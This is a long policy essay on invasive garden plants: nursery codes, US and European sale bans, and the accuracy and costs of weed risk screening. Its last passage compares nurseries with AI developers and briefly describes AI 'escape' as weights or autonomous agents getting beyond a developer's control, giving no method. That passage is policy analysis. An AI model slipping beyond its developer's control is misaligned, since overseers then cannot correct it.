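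Commercial value, which the aquatic trade association had lobbied to protect, seems to explain the other omissions better than distribution does. Curly waterweed was dropped from the list although it was in fewer squares than either water fern or pigmyweed, both of which ministers banned. Water hyacinth, the least widespread of the 15, was also dropped. It seldom survives a British winter, which is a fair reason not to ban it, but curly waterweed is hardy.

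Timing and politics also made the ban weakest where it was most needed. Of the five plants on the final list, Hulme and colleagues expect the ban to help most against floating pennywort and water primrose, which were still rare, with water primrose in fewer than 1% of squares. If a government waits until a plant is a proven nuisance, the plant will usually have spread and become popular with gardeners.

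In this case lobbying delayed the bans only briefly. The EU's first list banned curly waterweed and water hyacinth in 2016. *Non-native plant species subject to trade restrictions in the UK* (2024), a guide for members of the aquatic trade association OATA, explains that Britain kept the EU restrictions after it left. By then OATA was telling shops how to comply with a longer list than the one it had opposed.

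The EU's process also accommodates commercial interests. Under the 2014 regulation, species that are widely used and bring significant social and economic benefits are to receive "special attention". Once a plant is listed, shops have a year to sell their existing stock to private customers, according to *Commercial ownership*, the Environment and Resources Authority's guidance for businesses in Malta.

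Nobody seems to have counted EU-listed plants in the same shops before and after the bans, so the law's effect on sales is uncertain. The closest evidence comes from Belgium's water-garden centres, where the pond plants no longer sold by 2020 were those covered by both EU law and the voluntary code. This suggests that a ban works better than the code alone, but three other EU-banned plants were still on sale.

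Switzerland went further in September 2024 and banned sales of cherry laurel and butterfly bush, both of which Belgian growers had insisted on keeping. Swiss growers may have been more prepared than most to accept this. *Are Non-Native Plants Perceived to Be More Risky?*, a large survey of members of the national horticultural association, found years earlier that many accepted regulation of the trade, although they rated the environmental risk from invasive plants as only moderate. It is easier to accept regulation in general than a ban on a particular plant, so the survey may overstate support for the 2024 ban.

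### American bans since 2018

US states have begun to ban plants that nurseries sell in large numbers. The test case is the Callery pear, a white-flowered Asian tree that developers planted along streets and car parks for decades, usually as the cultivar 'Bradford'. It now forms thorny thickets on open ground.

Ohio was the first state to ban the Callery pear, under 2018 rules that covered 38 plants. Garden Center reported that existing nursery inspectors would look for the banned plants, so the state didn't need a new inspectorate. The pear had a five-year grace period, which kept sales legal until January 2023. South Carolina's ban followed in October 2024, timed to the day nurseries renew their licences, according to the National Invasive Species Information Center. Pennsylvania had by then listed both the pear and Japanese barberry. Nursery Management, a trade magazine, reported that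 the state's pear ban would start in February 2022, with enforcement phased in over two years.

The pace has picked up since 2025:

- Missouri's legislature voted in May 2025 to stop nurseries from buying or selling Callery pear, burning bush, climbing euonymus and several other plants, as reported in KCUR's *Missouri just passed a ban on selling Callery Pears* (2025).
- New Jersey's governor signed a ban on 30 species in January 2026, on his last day in office. CBS News' *Funky-smelling Bradford pear tree among 30 invasive species getting banned* names the pear, barberry and running bamboo among them, and says the rules will phase in over several years.
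- Michigan added six plants in May 2026, including barberry, the pear and water hyacinth, with bans starting in stages from 19 June, according to Michigan State University's *Michigan expands invasive plant list* (2026).
- Illinois has listed nine more plants. WTTW News' *Callery Pear Leads New Additions to Illinois' List of Invasive Plant Species* gives 1 January 2028 as the date when selling or planting the pear becomes illegal.

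Maryland is a useful case because the state tried warnings first. Shops could previously sell some invasive plants if they displayed a sign identifying them as invasive. A 2024 law introduced a new assessment, and plants that fail it now go on a single prohibited list. The BayNet's *Maryland tightens regulations on invasive plants as new rules take effect* (2026) reports that the expanded list took effect on 15 January 2026, with a year for nurseries to clear potted stock. The timetable in the Maryland Department of Agriculture's *Invasive Plant Protection & Control* runs to January 2028 for Callery pear, two Asian wisterias and several bamboos. The department's *Maryland Prohibited Invasive Plant Law and Regulations* records that the state added more species in July, including chocolate vine and leatherleaf mahonia.

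The *Massachusetts Prohibited Plant List* had 151 species in February 2026, more than five times as many as Belgium's 2011 consensus list, and it covers every cultivar and hybrid of those species. Elsewhere, some bans exempt supposedly sterile cultivars, which leaves a gap. About half of the illegal offers of federal noxious weeds in the 2021 study were for a red-leaved cultivar of cogongrass that breeders market as sterile.

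Long lists can also go out of date. Wisconsin DNR last revised its rule in 2015 and has been working on another revision. Until a list is revised, a plant that is not on it stays legal, even if it proves invasive. Inspectors looking for water lettuce in the Minneapolis area found it in eight garden centres, according to Hennepin County's *AIS in Pet Stores and Garden Centers*. The state wanted to detect the plant early but had not banned it. Connecticut banned the same plant but, on its council's advice, made it legal again in 2009.

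Most of the new laws are too recent to judge by what shops sell. The exception is Ohio's pear ban, which has been in force for almost four years. Comparing how many garden centres sell the tree in Ohio and in a neighbouring state that still allowed it would be cheap and would show more about whether bans work than another national search.

### What the trade and its codes contributed

The timetables of the American bans show the trade's interests most clearly. A nursery tree takes several years to reach a saleable size, so a ban without notice would leave growers with fields of stock they would have to destroy. Grace periods reduce these losses and probably make a ban easier to pass, but they also let nurseries keep selling invasive plants in the meantime. The new laws mostly do not apply to existing gardens, so each pear tree sold in Ohio between 2018 and 2023 can go on producing fruit for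 the rest of its life.

Virginia went beyond delay, because its legal definition of a noxious weed excluded any plant that growers propagated commercially there. This protected plants that sold well from a ban. WHRO (2026) reports that a new law closes a loophole in how the state bans plants from sale. Belgium's negotiators had used a similar test to keep valuable plants off their list, but they had to argue for each plant separately.

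It is hard to blame the voluntary codes for how long the bans took, even though Missouri's legislature passed its ban more than 23 years after the workshop behind the St. Louis Declaration met in the state in December 2001. Connecticut set up its council in 2003, a year after the Declaration, and gave the nursery trade a seat on it. The 2005 code did not keep British ministers from proposing 15 plants for a possible ban two years later. The American codes were also so little known among the San Francisco nurseries that they can hardly have reassured legislators or prepared growers for a law.

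There is better evidence that a negotiated list can make a ban easier for the trade to accept when it names the same plants. Belgian businesses that joined the 2011 code had already agreed to give up seven of the water plants in the government's planned import decree, and Dutch shops had stopped selling floating pennywort and parrot's feather four years before the EU banned them. But the Belgian growers' association that had approved the code later objected when the EU added plants that the agreement did not cover.

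## Can invasive plants be identified before they are sold?

Most plants on the voluntary and legal lists had been on sale for decades before anyone listed them. To stop a plant like barberry sooner, nurseries or governments have to judge its risk before it does any damage, usually with a weed risk assessment.

### How the scoring works

Paul Pheloung developed the best-known system while he worked for Western Australia's agriculture department. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system*, an assessor answers up to 49 questions about a plant's history and distribution, undesirable traits and biology. Typically, a yes adds a point, a no subtracts one and an unknown answer leaves the score unchanged. Importers may bring in a plant that scores below 1, but not one that scores above 6. Scientists chose these cut-offs by testing the system on 370 species,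 from serious weeds to useful plants.

A plant that scores from 1 to 6 is also kept out, pending further evaluation. The Australian Department of Agriculture tells the importer what information is missing and will reassess the plant if more becomes available.

A nursery trade that screens its own plants wants fewer false alarms. Conser, Reichard and their co-authors designed the Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) tool for ornamentals with this in mind, as part of California's PlantRight campaign. Conser and colleagues started with 56 questions from existing systems and tried them on 35 plants. They dropped questions that failed to separate invaders from harmless plants, that assessors could seldom answer, or that were biased. For example, researchers seldom study whether a plant poisons its neighbours until it is already invasive. Nineteen questions remained:

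| Subject | Questions | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalised or invasive elsewhere | 3 | 6 |
| Related species invasive in a similar climate | 1 | 1 |
| Native climate matches the new region | 1 | 2 |
| Harm, such as displacing native plants, fuelling fires or forming thickets | 4 | 4 |
| Reproduction, by seed, sprouts or fragments | 7 | 7 |
| Dispersal by animals, wind, water or people | 3 | 3 |

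A plant with 10 points or fewer passes, one with 11 to 13 needs further evaluation, and one with 14 or more fails.

It is reasonable to weight a plant's record elsewhere heavily, because a species that has invaded one region could well invade another with a similar climate. But a plant that nobody has grown outside its native range has no such record, so it can't earn those six points or the point for displacing native plants in places it has invaded. It would fail only if it earned at least 14 of the remaining 16 points.

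Japanese barberry shows how much a plant's record can change its score. If an assessor in Boston had used the tool in 1875, knowing what botanists now know about the shrub's biology, barberry would have scored points for the climate, a weedy relative, thickets, underground shoots, plentiful seed and birds that eat its berries. These come to roughly 8 to 11 points, so it would probably have passed, or at worst needed a second look. Its record since then adds seven points, for a total of 15 to 18, and it would clearly fail.

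### What the accuracy figures measure

Conser and colleagues tested the finished tool on 57 invasive plants and 37 harmless ones that were already growing in California. No invasive plant passed, although four fell in the middle band. Of the harmless plants, 36 passed and one fell in the middle band. If middle-band results count as mistakes, the tool correctly classified about 93% of the invasive plants and 97% of the harmless ones.

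These excellent results probably overstate the tool's accuracy. Conser and colleagues chose the cut-offs after plotting the scores of these same 94 plants, so the cut-offs were bound to fit them well. They also took most of the invaders from California's inventory of invasive plants and the harmless ones from lists of plants recommended to gardeners. A breeder's new plant may be much harder to classify than either group. The test plants were also unusually well documented, and assessors could answer an average of 97% of the questions about them. The researchers did make the test more realistic by ignoring what each invader had done in California, which an assessor would not know about a new plant.

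According to Simmons in *Horticulture Invasives Prevention*, PlantRight was using a 20-question version by late 2022, with a stated accuracy of 97%. A better test of its accuracy would score plants before they went on sale and then check whether the plants later became invasive, but for shrubs that would take decades.

Researchers have tested the Australian system on islands and continents, in temperate and tropical climates. Gordon (2008) reports in *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* that, on average, the system rejected 90% of major invaders and accepted 70% of harmless plants. A second round of questions cut the share of plants needing further evaluation from 27% to 10%. Results for harmless plants vary between tests, from 21% to 75% in the studies that Conser and colleagues cite.

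### One thousand new plants

Suppose that nurseries want to introduce 1,000 new ornamentals, 10 of which would become invasive. A screening test that is right 90% of the time for both invasive and harmless plants would flag 9 of the 10 invasive plants, but also 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged plants, or one in twelve, would become invasive, so a nursery owner would be right to object that a flagged plant is probably harmless.

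The same test would look far better on a sample like the Californian one. Of 57 invaders and 37 harmless plants, it would flag about 51 invaders and 4 harmless plants, so 93% of the flagged plants would be invaders. The test's error rate is the same in both cases, but the trade has 99 harmless plants for every invader, while the sample has more invaders than harmless plants. An accuracy figure means little to an importer without the base rate, which is the share of invaders among the plants being screened.

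The PRE tool's lower rate of false alarms would help. If it wrongly flagged one harmless plant in 37, it would flag about 27 of the 990, and roughly a quarter of all flagged plants would be invaders. But that rate is based on only one mistake among 37 plants, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, which would mean about 140 false alarms.

Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung examined this problem in Pheloung's own system in *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness*. They pointed out that weeds made up a larger share of the plants used to develop the system than they normally would among imports. After correcting for this, they found that the chance of a plant with a given score being a weed depended heavily on the base rate of weeds among imports, which nobody knows precisely. They still thought the system's verdicts made sense if letting in a weed by mistake is very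 expensive.

### Why screening can still pay

Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (*Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, 2007) accept that screening excludes many harmless plants for every invader it catches. They compared the value of the trade lost under Australia's screening programme with the damage avoided, over periods from 10 to 500 years. The avoided damage was worth more than the lost trade across the range of assumptions they considered reasonable.

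The Union of Concerned Scientists, which wanted the United States to adopt screening, published some of the study's figures. Of 25,360 foreign plant species introduced to Australia, 1,366 (5.4%) had become invasive and caused economic harm. The study estimated that screening would pay for itself in just over ten years and save up to $1.8 billion over 50 years. Screening cost about $213,000 a year to run, which is small compared with the damage. The damage estimate was deliberately low. Lodge told O'Donnell (2006), in *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study*, that it consisted largely of direct costs such as herbicide and left out the value of the time people spent weeding.

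Springborn, Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States*, give a rule for deciding whether to admit a plant. Let *T* be the benefit from trading it, *D* the damage if it invades, and *p* the probability that it will. Admitting the plant is worth *T* − *pD* on average and rejecting it is worth nothing, so an importing country should reject it when *p* is greater than *T*/*D*. Springborn and colleagues estimate *T* at $281,000 to $410,000 per species and *D* at $6.4 million to $9.3 million. The break-even probability, *T*/*D*, is about 4.4% at either end of these ranges.

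In the example, a flagged plant has an 8.3% chance of invading, so rejecting it is sensible even though it is probably harmless. At the higher values, turning away all 108 would forgo about $44 million in trade and avoid about $84 million in damage. But the answer changes with the base rate and the rate of false alarms. The table applies those values to 1,000 plants and a test that catches 90% of invaders:

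| Share of plants that would invade | Harmless plants wrongly flagged | Invaders among the flagged plants | Result of rejecting all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 of 108 | gain of $40 million |
| 1% | 30% | 9 of 306 | loss of $42 million |
| 5% | 10% | 45 of 140 | gain of $362 million |
| 5% | 30% | 45 of 330 | gain of $284 million |

The Australian system's average accuracy corresponds to the rows with 30% false alarms. Screening at that accuracy easily pays for itself at roughly the base rate Keller and colleagues used, but it loses money at 1%, the top of the range Conser and colleagues give for American ornamentals. To break even at 1%, a test would have to wrongly flag fewer than about a fifth of harmless plants. Much of the disagreement about whether screening pays therefore comes from different estimates of how many garden plants are invaders.

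Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management*, give a reason to think that the losses from false alarms are small. A wider choice of plants adds little to total trade, because customers who can't buy one shrub will usually spend the money on another. This is the same substitution argument used for voluntary codes, and it is weak where no other plant does the same job.

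Philip Hulme was more sceptical a few years earlier. In *Weed risk assessment* (2012), he argued that so few plants become invasive that such assessments are usually too inaccurate to be useful, even after allowing for the costs and benefits. Experts are biased in judging plants and measure harm inconsistently. He suggested that even with better questionnaires, assessors might predict invasions no better than they could from a plant's record elsewhere and how well the climate suits it.

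A test on fish gives this last point some support. Lodge and colleagues describe a check that used only climate and history elsewhere to assess 154 foreign freshwater fish species introduced to the continental United States. It flagged 74% of the species that went on to do major damage and 16% of those that never established themselves. This is quite good for two pieces of information, but the check would have let in about a quarter of the most damaging species.

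Hulme proposed putting more effort into finding and controlling plants soon after they start to spread. Early detection is worth paying for, but it suits stray weeds better than popular shrubs. By the time anyone noticed that a bestselling hedge was spreading, nurseries might have planted it in every town. Five years after making that proposal, Hulme and his colleagues included risk assessments in their proposals for the trade.

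### The wait before a plant spreads

Hulme expected early detection to be feasible because many plants spend a long time in the wild before they become invasive, a delay ecologists call a lag. Some of the lag is biological, since a tree may take years to produce its first seed, and its seedlings need years more. The rest may occur because a small population growing at a steady rate takes decades to become large. Suppose a garden shrub has escaped and the number of wild plants grows by 10% a year, starting from 10. There will be 1,000 after about 48 years, scattered over a whole county, and 100,000 after about 97 years. The growth rate is the same throughout, but for the first half-century there are too few plants for a botanist to be likely to notice them.

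Lists of known invaders therefore lag behind the trade. A plant gets onto a list only after it has escaped, spread and attracted attention, and officials or negotiators have agreed to list it. Nurseries can keep selling it in the meantime. Breeders also keep introducing new plants. Conser and colleagues report that the number of cultivars in North America rose from 29,000 in 1987 to 105,000 in 2008, an average increase of about 3,600 a year. Many of the new cultivars must have been forms of species already on sale, but no committee could have studied them all.

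Lags also make it hard to say which plants are harmless. The plants classed as harmless in the Californian test had been grown there for at least 30 years with no record of escape. Barberry, which reached Boston around 1875, might well have met that standard in 1905. The only supposedly harmless plant that the PRE tool did not clear was the golden rain tree, which has reportedly become invasive in Texas and Florida. This counted as an error in the accuracy figures, but the warning may prove correct. If more of the plants now considered harmless start to spread, the true base rate is higher than the 1% estimate, and screening is more useful than it appears.

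### Breeding plants that set no seed

Nurseries would generally rather sell a harmless version of a popular plant than stop selling it. Researchers contacted 987 growers in the south-eastern United States for *Insights from Southeastern US Nursery Growers Guide Research for Sterile Ornamental Cultivars* (2019). Only 14% replied, but 74% of those viewed research into sterile cultivars favorably. Their first priority was heavenly bamboo, an evergreen shrub with red berries. Respondents sold between $15.7 million and $22.8 million of it in 2015.

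Because of such figures, breeders prefer changing a plant to banning it. In *Development and Evaluation of Landscape Plant Cultivars with Reduced Fertility*, Contreras, Ranney and colleagues acknowledge that some introduced plants disrupt natural communities, but stress that many foreign garden plants are valuable to the trade, raise property values and provide ecosystem services.

A common way to make a plant sterile is to give it three sets of chromosomes. Breeders double the usual two sets to get a plant with four, then cross it with an ordinary one. The offspring inherit three sets, which can't divide evenly when the plant makes pollen and egg cells, so few or no viable seeds form. The University of Florida has used this approach on lantana since 2004. Its breeders tested hundreds of lines for fruit and working pollen, and in 2017 released two cultivars that are sterile as both male and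 female parents. Lantana was a good target because it brought in more money than any other plant Florida's growers had refused to give up.

To find out whether a cultivar is safe, researchers grow it for a year or more, preferably in several places, and count its fruit and viable seeds. They also need to know whether its traits remain stable. The heavenly bamboos tested in northern and southern Florida varied widely in how much fruit they produced, and by 2019 the university had approved three of them. Its researchers have since published a *Summary of 26 Heavenly Bamboo Selections Evaluated for Invasive Potential in Florida*. The university also recommends seven of its own Mexican petunia cultivars, though only "with caution".

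A trial of Chinese privet, a hedging shrub, produced a more worrying result. The variegated cultivars bore far less fruit than the green wild form, as breeders had hoped, but by 72 weeks one of them had partly reverted to the invasive green form. A hedge may stand for decades, and few gardeners will cut out each green shoot.

Cultivars that produce fewer seeds are a much weaker answer than those that produce none. *Will the use of Less Fecund Cultivars Reduce the Invasiveness* (Knight, Havens and Vitt, 2011) combined evidence on cultivars with models of how plant populations grow. According to the Ecological Society of America's *Shrubs Bred for Sparse Seeds Still Spread* (2011), the models covered 19 common trees, shrubs, herbs and grasses, and predicted that populations of the long-lived species would keep growing even with 95% fewer seeds.

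Barberry's seed counts help to explain this surprising result. A shrub in good light bears about 1,500 seeds a year. A cultivar with 95% fewer would bear 75 a year, but that would still add up to 1,500 over 20 years, and established barberries seldom die. Only one of those seeds needs to grow into an adult to replace the parent, and if two do, the population doubles. The same cut would matter much more for an annual weed, which has only one chance to set seed.

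The seedlings may also be more fertile than their parent. Growers usually propagate a cultivar from cuttings, so every plant they sell is genetically the same, but its seeds vary genetically. Knight and colleagues warn that plants grown from seed may not share the cultivar's low fertility. They consider a cultivar safe only if it produces no seed and can't spread by other means, such as roots or fragments.

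That standard is strict but sensible, and it does not rule out the breeders' work. Florida's sterile lantanas, which appeared six years after the paper, go well beyond reducing the seed crop. But breeders must also show that a sterile plant doesn't spread vegetatively. Massachusetts bans every cultivar of the species on its list, even those shown to meet both conditions. Exempting such cultivars would be fairer, provided that officials could withdraw the exemption.

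### The red cogongrass

Cogongrass is the clearest example of the risk of exempting a cultivar too soon. It is a tall Asian grass that spreads by underground stems and crowds out other plants. According to the Maryland Invasive Species Council's *Curse You, Red Baron!*, it reached the United States by accident early in the twentieth century, as packing in crates of Japanese oranges, and was growing wild in Alabama by 1912. People later imported more from the Philippines to feed livestock, but it made poor fodder. It is now a federal noxious weed.

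A smaller, red-leaved form of *Imperata cylindrica* is known to gardeners as Japanese blood grass, or 'Red Baron'. Nurseries sold it widely, believing it was sterile, and it dominated the illegal offers of federally listed weeds in the national market search. The law is confusing. Bugwood Wiki's *Imperata cylindrica* describes 'Red Baron' as an exception to the federal listing, while the Maryland council says that moving the species between states requires a federal permit. A seller who had read only about the exception could easily think the plant was legal and safe.

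'Red Baron' grass is not safe. The Maryland council reports that it can revert to the aggressive green form, and that even red plants have produced fertile seed and new seedlings. According to Clemson Extension, the red grass grows to 2 feet and the green form to 4 to 5 feet, so once a clump starts to revert, the green shoots can probably outgrow the red ones. Even a sterile form would not be safe, because the plant does not need seed to spread.

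Like other gardeners, the professionals at Lewis Ginter Botanical Garden (2021) in Virginia planted the red grass as a safe, non-invasive cultivar. They later found that their patch had reverted, although the leaves still had a reddish tint. South Carolina has since halted sales of 'Red Baron', but clumps bought earlier can still turn green.

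## Does ending sales slow an invasion?

Codes, bans and screening are all based on the assumption that if nurseries sell fewer invasive plants, fewer will grow wild. Most of the evidence for this comes from old nursery catalogues. Researchers use them to find out which plants gardeners could buy a century or more ago, then check which of those now grow outside gardens.

### What the catalogues show

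Dawes and colleagues took their New Zealand sample from 29 catalogues published between 1861 and 1992, about one every five years from 1895. They counted how many of these offered each of their 956 species. The median was 2 catalogues for species that had never naturalised, 4.5 for those that had naturalised without becoming official weeds, and 8 for the weeds.

They then built a model from the catalogue counts, 12 plant traits and the share of each plant family that has naturalised somewhere in the world. The model combines thousands of small decision trees. Each tree sorts species by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a plant grows above a certain height, and each new tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The catalogue count supplied 25% of the model's power to tell naturalised species from the rest, almost as much as height (26%) and more than plant family (14%).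 The 25% describes the model, so it does not mean that sales caused a quarter of the naturalisations. If one naturalised species and one other species were picked at random, the model would give the naturalised one the higher score about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

American catalogues give a similar result. In *Propagule pressure from historic U.S. plant sales explains establishment but not invasion*, Fertakos and Bradley (2024) tested whether a plant's sales history predicts what it does later. According to *Under pressure*, a summary of their study, sales history strongly predicted which of 11,408 species sold by nurseries between 1719 and 1978 had established themselves. A species was more likely to have established itself if nurseries in at least eight places had offered it. That threshold is low today, when a chain like Home Depot could put a new shrub into hundreds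 of shops in one season.

*The horticultural trade and ornamental plant invasions in Britain* (2007) examines a random sample of 534 foreign ornamentals on sale in the nineteenth century. Botanists have recorded 27% of them outside cultivation, and 30% of those, or about 43 species, have become established. The plants that escaped were on sale more often than the others, both in the nineteenth century and recently.

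The link with sales weakens at the later stages of invasion. In the British sample, market frequency barely helped explain which escaped plants established. In the American one, it was a poor predictor of which established plants became invasive. The New Zealand model's 80% fell to 63% when it was used to distinguish weeds from other naturalised species. One likely reason is that an established population produces its own seed and no longer depends on gardens. Another is that many rarely sold plants have dropped out of the comparison by then, leaving smaller differences in sales to analyse. New Zealand's weeds still had nearly twice the median count of its other naturalised plants, so sales may matter somewhat even at this stage.

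### Separating sales from time and traits

A plant that nurseries have sold for a century has had longer to escape than a recent arrival. A plant that grows anywhere will also sell well and escape easily, even if the sales don't help it spread. Researchers have tried to rule out both explanations for a link between sales and invasion.

Dawes and colleagues dealt with traits by comparing species from the same genera, which tend to be alike, and by including traits such as height and cold tolerance in the model. This helps, but they did not directly measure how well each plant's native climate matched New Zealand's. A good match could make a plant both popular and likely to naturalise.

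The effect of sales could not be separated from the effect of time, because the number of catalogues that listed a plant was strongly correlated (0.93) with the number of years between its first and last listing. The catalogues were about five years apart, so a plant listed in eight of them had usually been on the market for at least 35 years. The number of catalogues also doesn't show how many plants people bought.

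*Naturalization of ornamental plants in the United States depends on cultivation* (Kinlock, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is better on this point. It uses 319 catalogues and newspaper advertisements from 1719 to 1946, which offered 3,949 foreign ornamentals, 41% of which have naturalised. The years since a plant first appeared and the number of catalogues that listed it were each linked to naturalisation with the other held constant, and the number of catalogues had a particularly strong effect.

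However, sales history explained only about 13% of the variation in which plants naturalised in which states. Adding plant traits and past land use raised this to between 14% and 19%. When Kinlock and colleagues also let each species have its own underlying tendency to naturalise, the figure rose to about half, so much depends on unmeasured features of the plants. The model also can't distinguish a plant that escaped from a garden in Ohio from one that spread there from Pennsylvania.

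Dehnen-Schmutz, Touza and colleagues (2007), in *A century of the ornamental plant trade and its impact*, recorded the availability and seed prices of 506 ornamental species in Britain every 20 years from 1885 to 1985. Wide availability and cheap seed predicted which species had escaped 20 years later better than which had escaped at the time of the listing. This delay is expected if gardeners bought the seed, the plants matured and their offspring then escaped. It is harder to explain if nurseries were stocking plants that already grew wild nearby.

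The price result is more ambiguous. Gardeners presumably buy more seed when it is cheap, but a plant that produces a lot of seed is also cheap to supply and likely to escape whatever its price.

Together, these studies make it likely that selling a plant widely helps it to naturalise. They provide much less evidence about what happens when sales stop, because they compare plants that sold more with plants that sold less.

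### Sales near invasions and in a warmer climate

*Horticulture Could Facilitate Invasive Plant Range Infilling and Range Expansion* (Beaury, Allen and colleagues, 2023) mapped 672 American nurseries selling 89 invasive plants. The researchers used the locations of customers who left reviews to estimate how far plants travel after a sale (Awkward Botany, *Horticulture’s Weedy Introductions in a Changing Climate*). Nurseries sold 49 of the 89 species (55%) within 21 kilometres of a recorded invasion. Americans travel a median of 21 kilometres to buy landscaping plants (Greenhouse Grower, *Are Nurseries at Fault for Spreading Invasive Species?*).

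Closeness alone is weak evidence that the nurseries were adding to those invasions. Garden centres are in populated areas, and so are many of the botanists who record wild plants. A common invader would often be recorded within 21 kilometres of a shop even if nobody had bought it there.

Climate maps show that nurseries were selling 73 of the 89 species in places where the climate already allowed them to invade. According to UMass Amherst, nurseries were selling 25 of the species in places that are unsuitable now but would become suitable with 2°C of warming. Gardeners can keep such a plant alive by watering or sheltering it, and its seedlings may begin to survive outside the garden as winters get milder. The university lists the Callery pear and the silk tree among the plants that horticulture could help spread. According to Awkward Botany, the study covered only about a tenth of the ornamentals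 known to be invasive in the United States, so the full number of such plants is probably higher.

Cold winters limit the spread of many garden plants in Québec, but *Explaining naturalization and invasiveness* warns that some species now on sale there could naturalise and then become invasive as the climate warms.

A suitable climate doesn't guarantee that a plant will spread. Klonner, Wessely and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of climate change and horticultural use on the spread*, simulated 15 garden plants that had not yet naturalised in Europe, year by year until 2090. Under two of their three warming scenarios, the plants occupied less land than they would have without warming, even though the suitable area grew on average. The plants were slow to reach newly suitable places, and some populations died out where the climate had become unsuitable. The American figure of 25 species is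 therefore best read as the number that could spread, not a forecast of how many will.

### How rare a plant has to become

In the European simulation, Klonner and colleagues tested six levels of planting, from 0.01% to 10% of the garden area where each species could grow. The level of planting explained 58% of the variation in how far the plants spread, while the climate scenario explained 3%. At the lowest level, escaped plants covered roughly a millionth of the area they covered at the highest, though three of the species account for most of that difference.

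A logarithmic curve fitted the relationship best, which means that each tenfold cut in planting reduces the spread by about the same amount. Going from 10% to 0.01% takes three tenfold cuts, so cutting the planting of a very popular species by 90% would achieve a third of the possible reduction, and halving it would achieve only a tenth.

This weakens the case for codes that only some nurseries follow. Klonner and colleagues think it unlikely that voluntary codes alone can prevent future invasions. But all 15 plants were herbs and grasses, so the curve may differ for shrubs and trees. The simulation also kept planting constant, so it shows the value of keeping a new plant rare but provides little evidence about withdrawing one that has already escaped.

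### New, spreading and widespread plants

When a nursery stops selling a shrub, the ones it has already sold go on producing seed, as do any that have escaped. A simple model with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose nurseries sell 1,000 plants of a species each year, and gardeners lose 5% of theirs a year. Every 100 garden plants give rise to one wild plant a year, and the wild population grows by 10% a year from its own seed. The table gives the number of wild plants after 20 years:

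| Species | Wild plants now | Garden plants now | Sales continue | Sales end now | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 1,000 | 3,390 | 425 | 87% |
| Spreading regionally | 1,000 | 10,000 | 13,940 | 10,970 | 21% |
| Widespread | 100,000 | 20,000 | 684,200 | 681,200 | 0.4% |

Ending sales prevents about 2,960 wild plants in every case. That is most of the invasion for the new species, but too small a share to notice for the widespread one. The model also overstates the benefit for the widespread species, because a real population stops growing when it runs out of space, and many of the extra seedlings from continued sales would then have nowhere to grow.

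New species are therefore the best targets for ending sales, and there are many candidates. *Climate change will increase the naturalization risk from garden plants in Europe* examines 783 garden plants that have naturalised elsewhere but not yet in Europe. The present climate suits 165 of them in more than 5% of the continent, though most of these will probably never cause trouble.

The table leaves out geography, which matters for a species that is spreading regionally. Suppose a shrub's wild range advances by one kilometre a year, and a town lies 50 kilometres beyond its edge. The wild plants would take 50 years to reach the town, but a garden centre there could start a new population this year. Ending sales in the town could therefore delay the shrub's arrival by up to 50 years. Ending them only where the shrub already grows wild would do almost nothing for the town. This supports the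 regional lists that Beaury's earlier study recommended, if they also cover places the plant has not yet reached. Her team has since published a list for the north-eastern United States of 24 commonly sold invasive plants that are likely to spread further as the climate warms, including butterfly bush and English ivy. It also suggests native alternatives, such as bottlebrush buckeye.

Ending local sales now would come too late to stop Japanese barberry from spreading further through the woods in the park at Morristown.

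The British trade used this argument against banning species that were already widespread. It is partly right, but a plant that looks common on a map can still be missing from most of the places it could invade. The British maps use ten-kilometre squares, each covering 10,000 hectares, and one colony is enough to mark a square as occupied.

Sales of a popular plant can also be large enough to matter after it has spread. If nurseries in the example sold 50,000 of the widespread plant a year, and gardens already held a million, ending sales would leave 12% fewer wild plants after 20 years. The plants already in gardens would still produce almost three times as many wild plants as the new sales would have, so persuading owners to dig up their plants could achieve more than a ban.

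Ending sales is also more useful when somebody is clearing the wild plants. If land managers removed all 100,000 plants in the original example, about 11,500 would be back after 20 years if sales continued and about 8,500 if they stopped, which is 26% fewer. It makes little sense to pay for clearing a wood while nearby garden centres still sell the plant.

### The field study that nobody seems to have done

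Nobody seems to have measured wild populations of a garden plant before and after a code or a ban. The surveys in California, the Netherlands and Connecticut counted plants in shops, and the catalogue studies did not cover the end of sales. The claim that withdrawing a plant slows its invasion therefore rests on correlations, simulations and a reasonable argument about seed.

The American bans on Callery pear offer a good chance to test whether ending sales slows an invasion, because they start at different times. The Illinois ban does not begin until 2028, so researchers could still make a baseline count in spring 2027, when the tree's flowers make it easy to spot. They would choose several hundred plots with no wild pears, some in Illinois and others in states where sales remain legal, and match them for climate, land use and distance from existing thickets. They would then return every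 few years to count new seedlings. They would also survey garden centres to check whether the ban had ended sales. Genetic tests could help distinguish seedlings that came from garden cultivars from those that came from pears already growing wild.

The most informative result would be the share of empty plots that gain pears. Suppose 10% would gain them within ten years if sales continued, and 5% if sales ended. The researchers would need about 430 plots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if neighbouring plots tended to have the same outcome. They would also need several states with sales and several without, because any two states differ in more than their laws.

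Trees sold in 2027 will fruit for decades, so finding no difference after five years would prove little. Studies of pond plants should produce results sooner, because many of these plants spread from fragments within a season. Botanists could use Dutch records from before and after 2011 to compare the water plants that shops withdrew that year with those that stayed on sale with a label. The two groups already differed before 2011, and EU bans began to cover some of the plants in 2016, leaving only about five years before the bans could affect the comparison. It would still directly test a voluntary agreement in the field, and much of the data may already exist.

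## What the nursery record implies for voluntary commitments by AI developers

Like nurseries, AI developers earn money by distributing something that may spread beyond recall, and many have promised to police themselves. A developer can't take back a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) once other people have copies, just as a nursery can't take back the seed of a shrub it has sold. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model. In AI, escape means that weights or agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) get beyond their developer's control.

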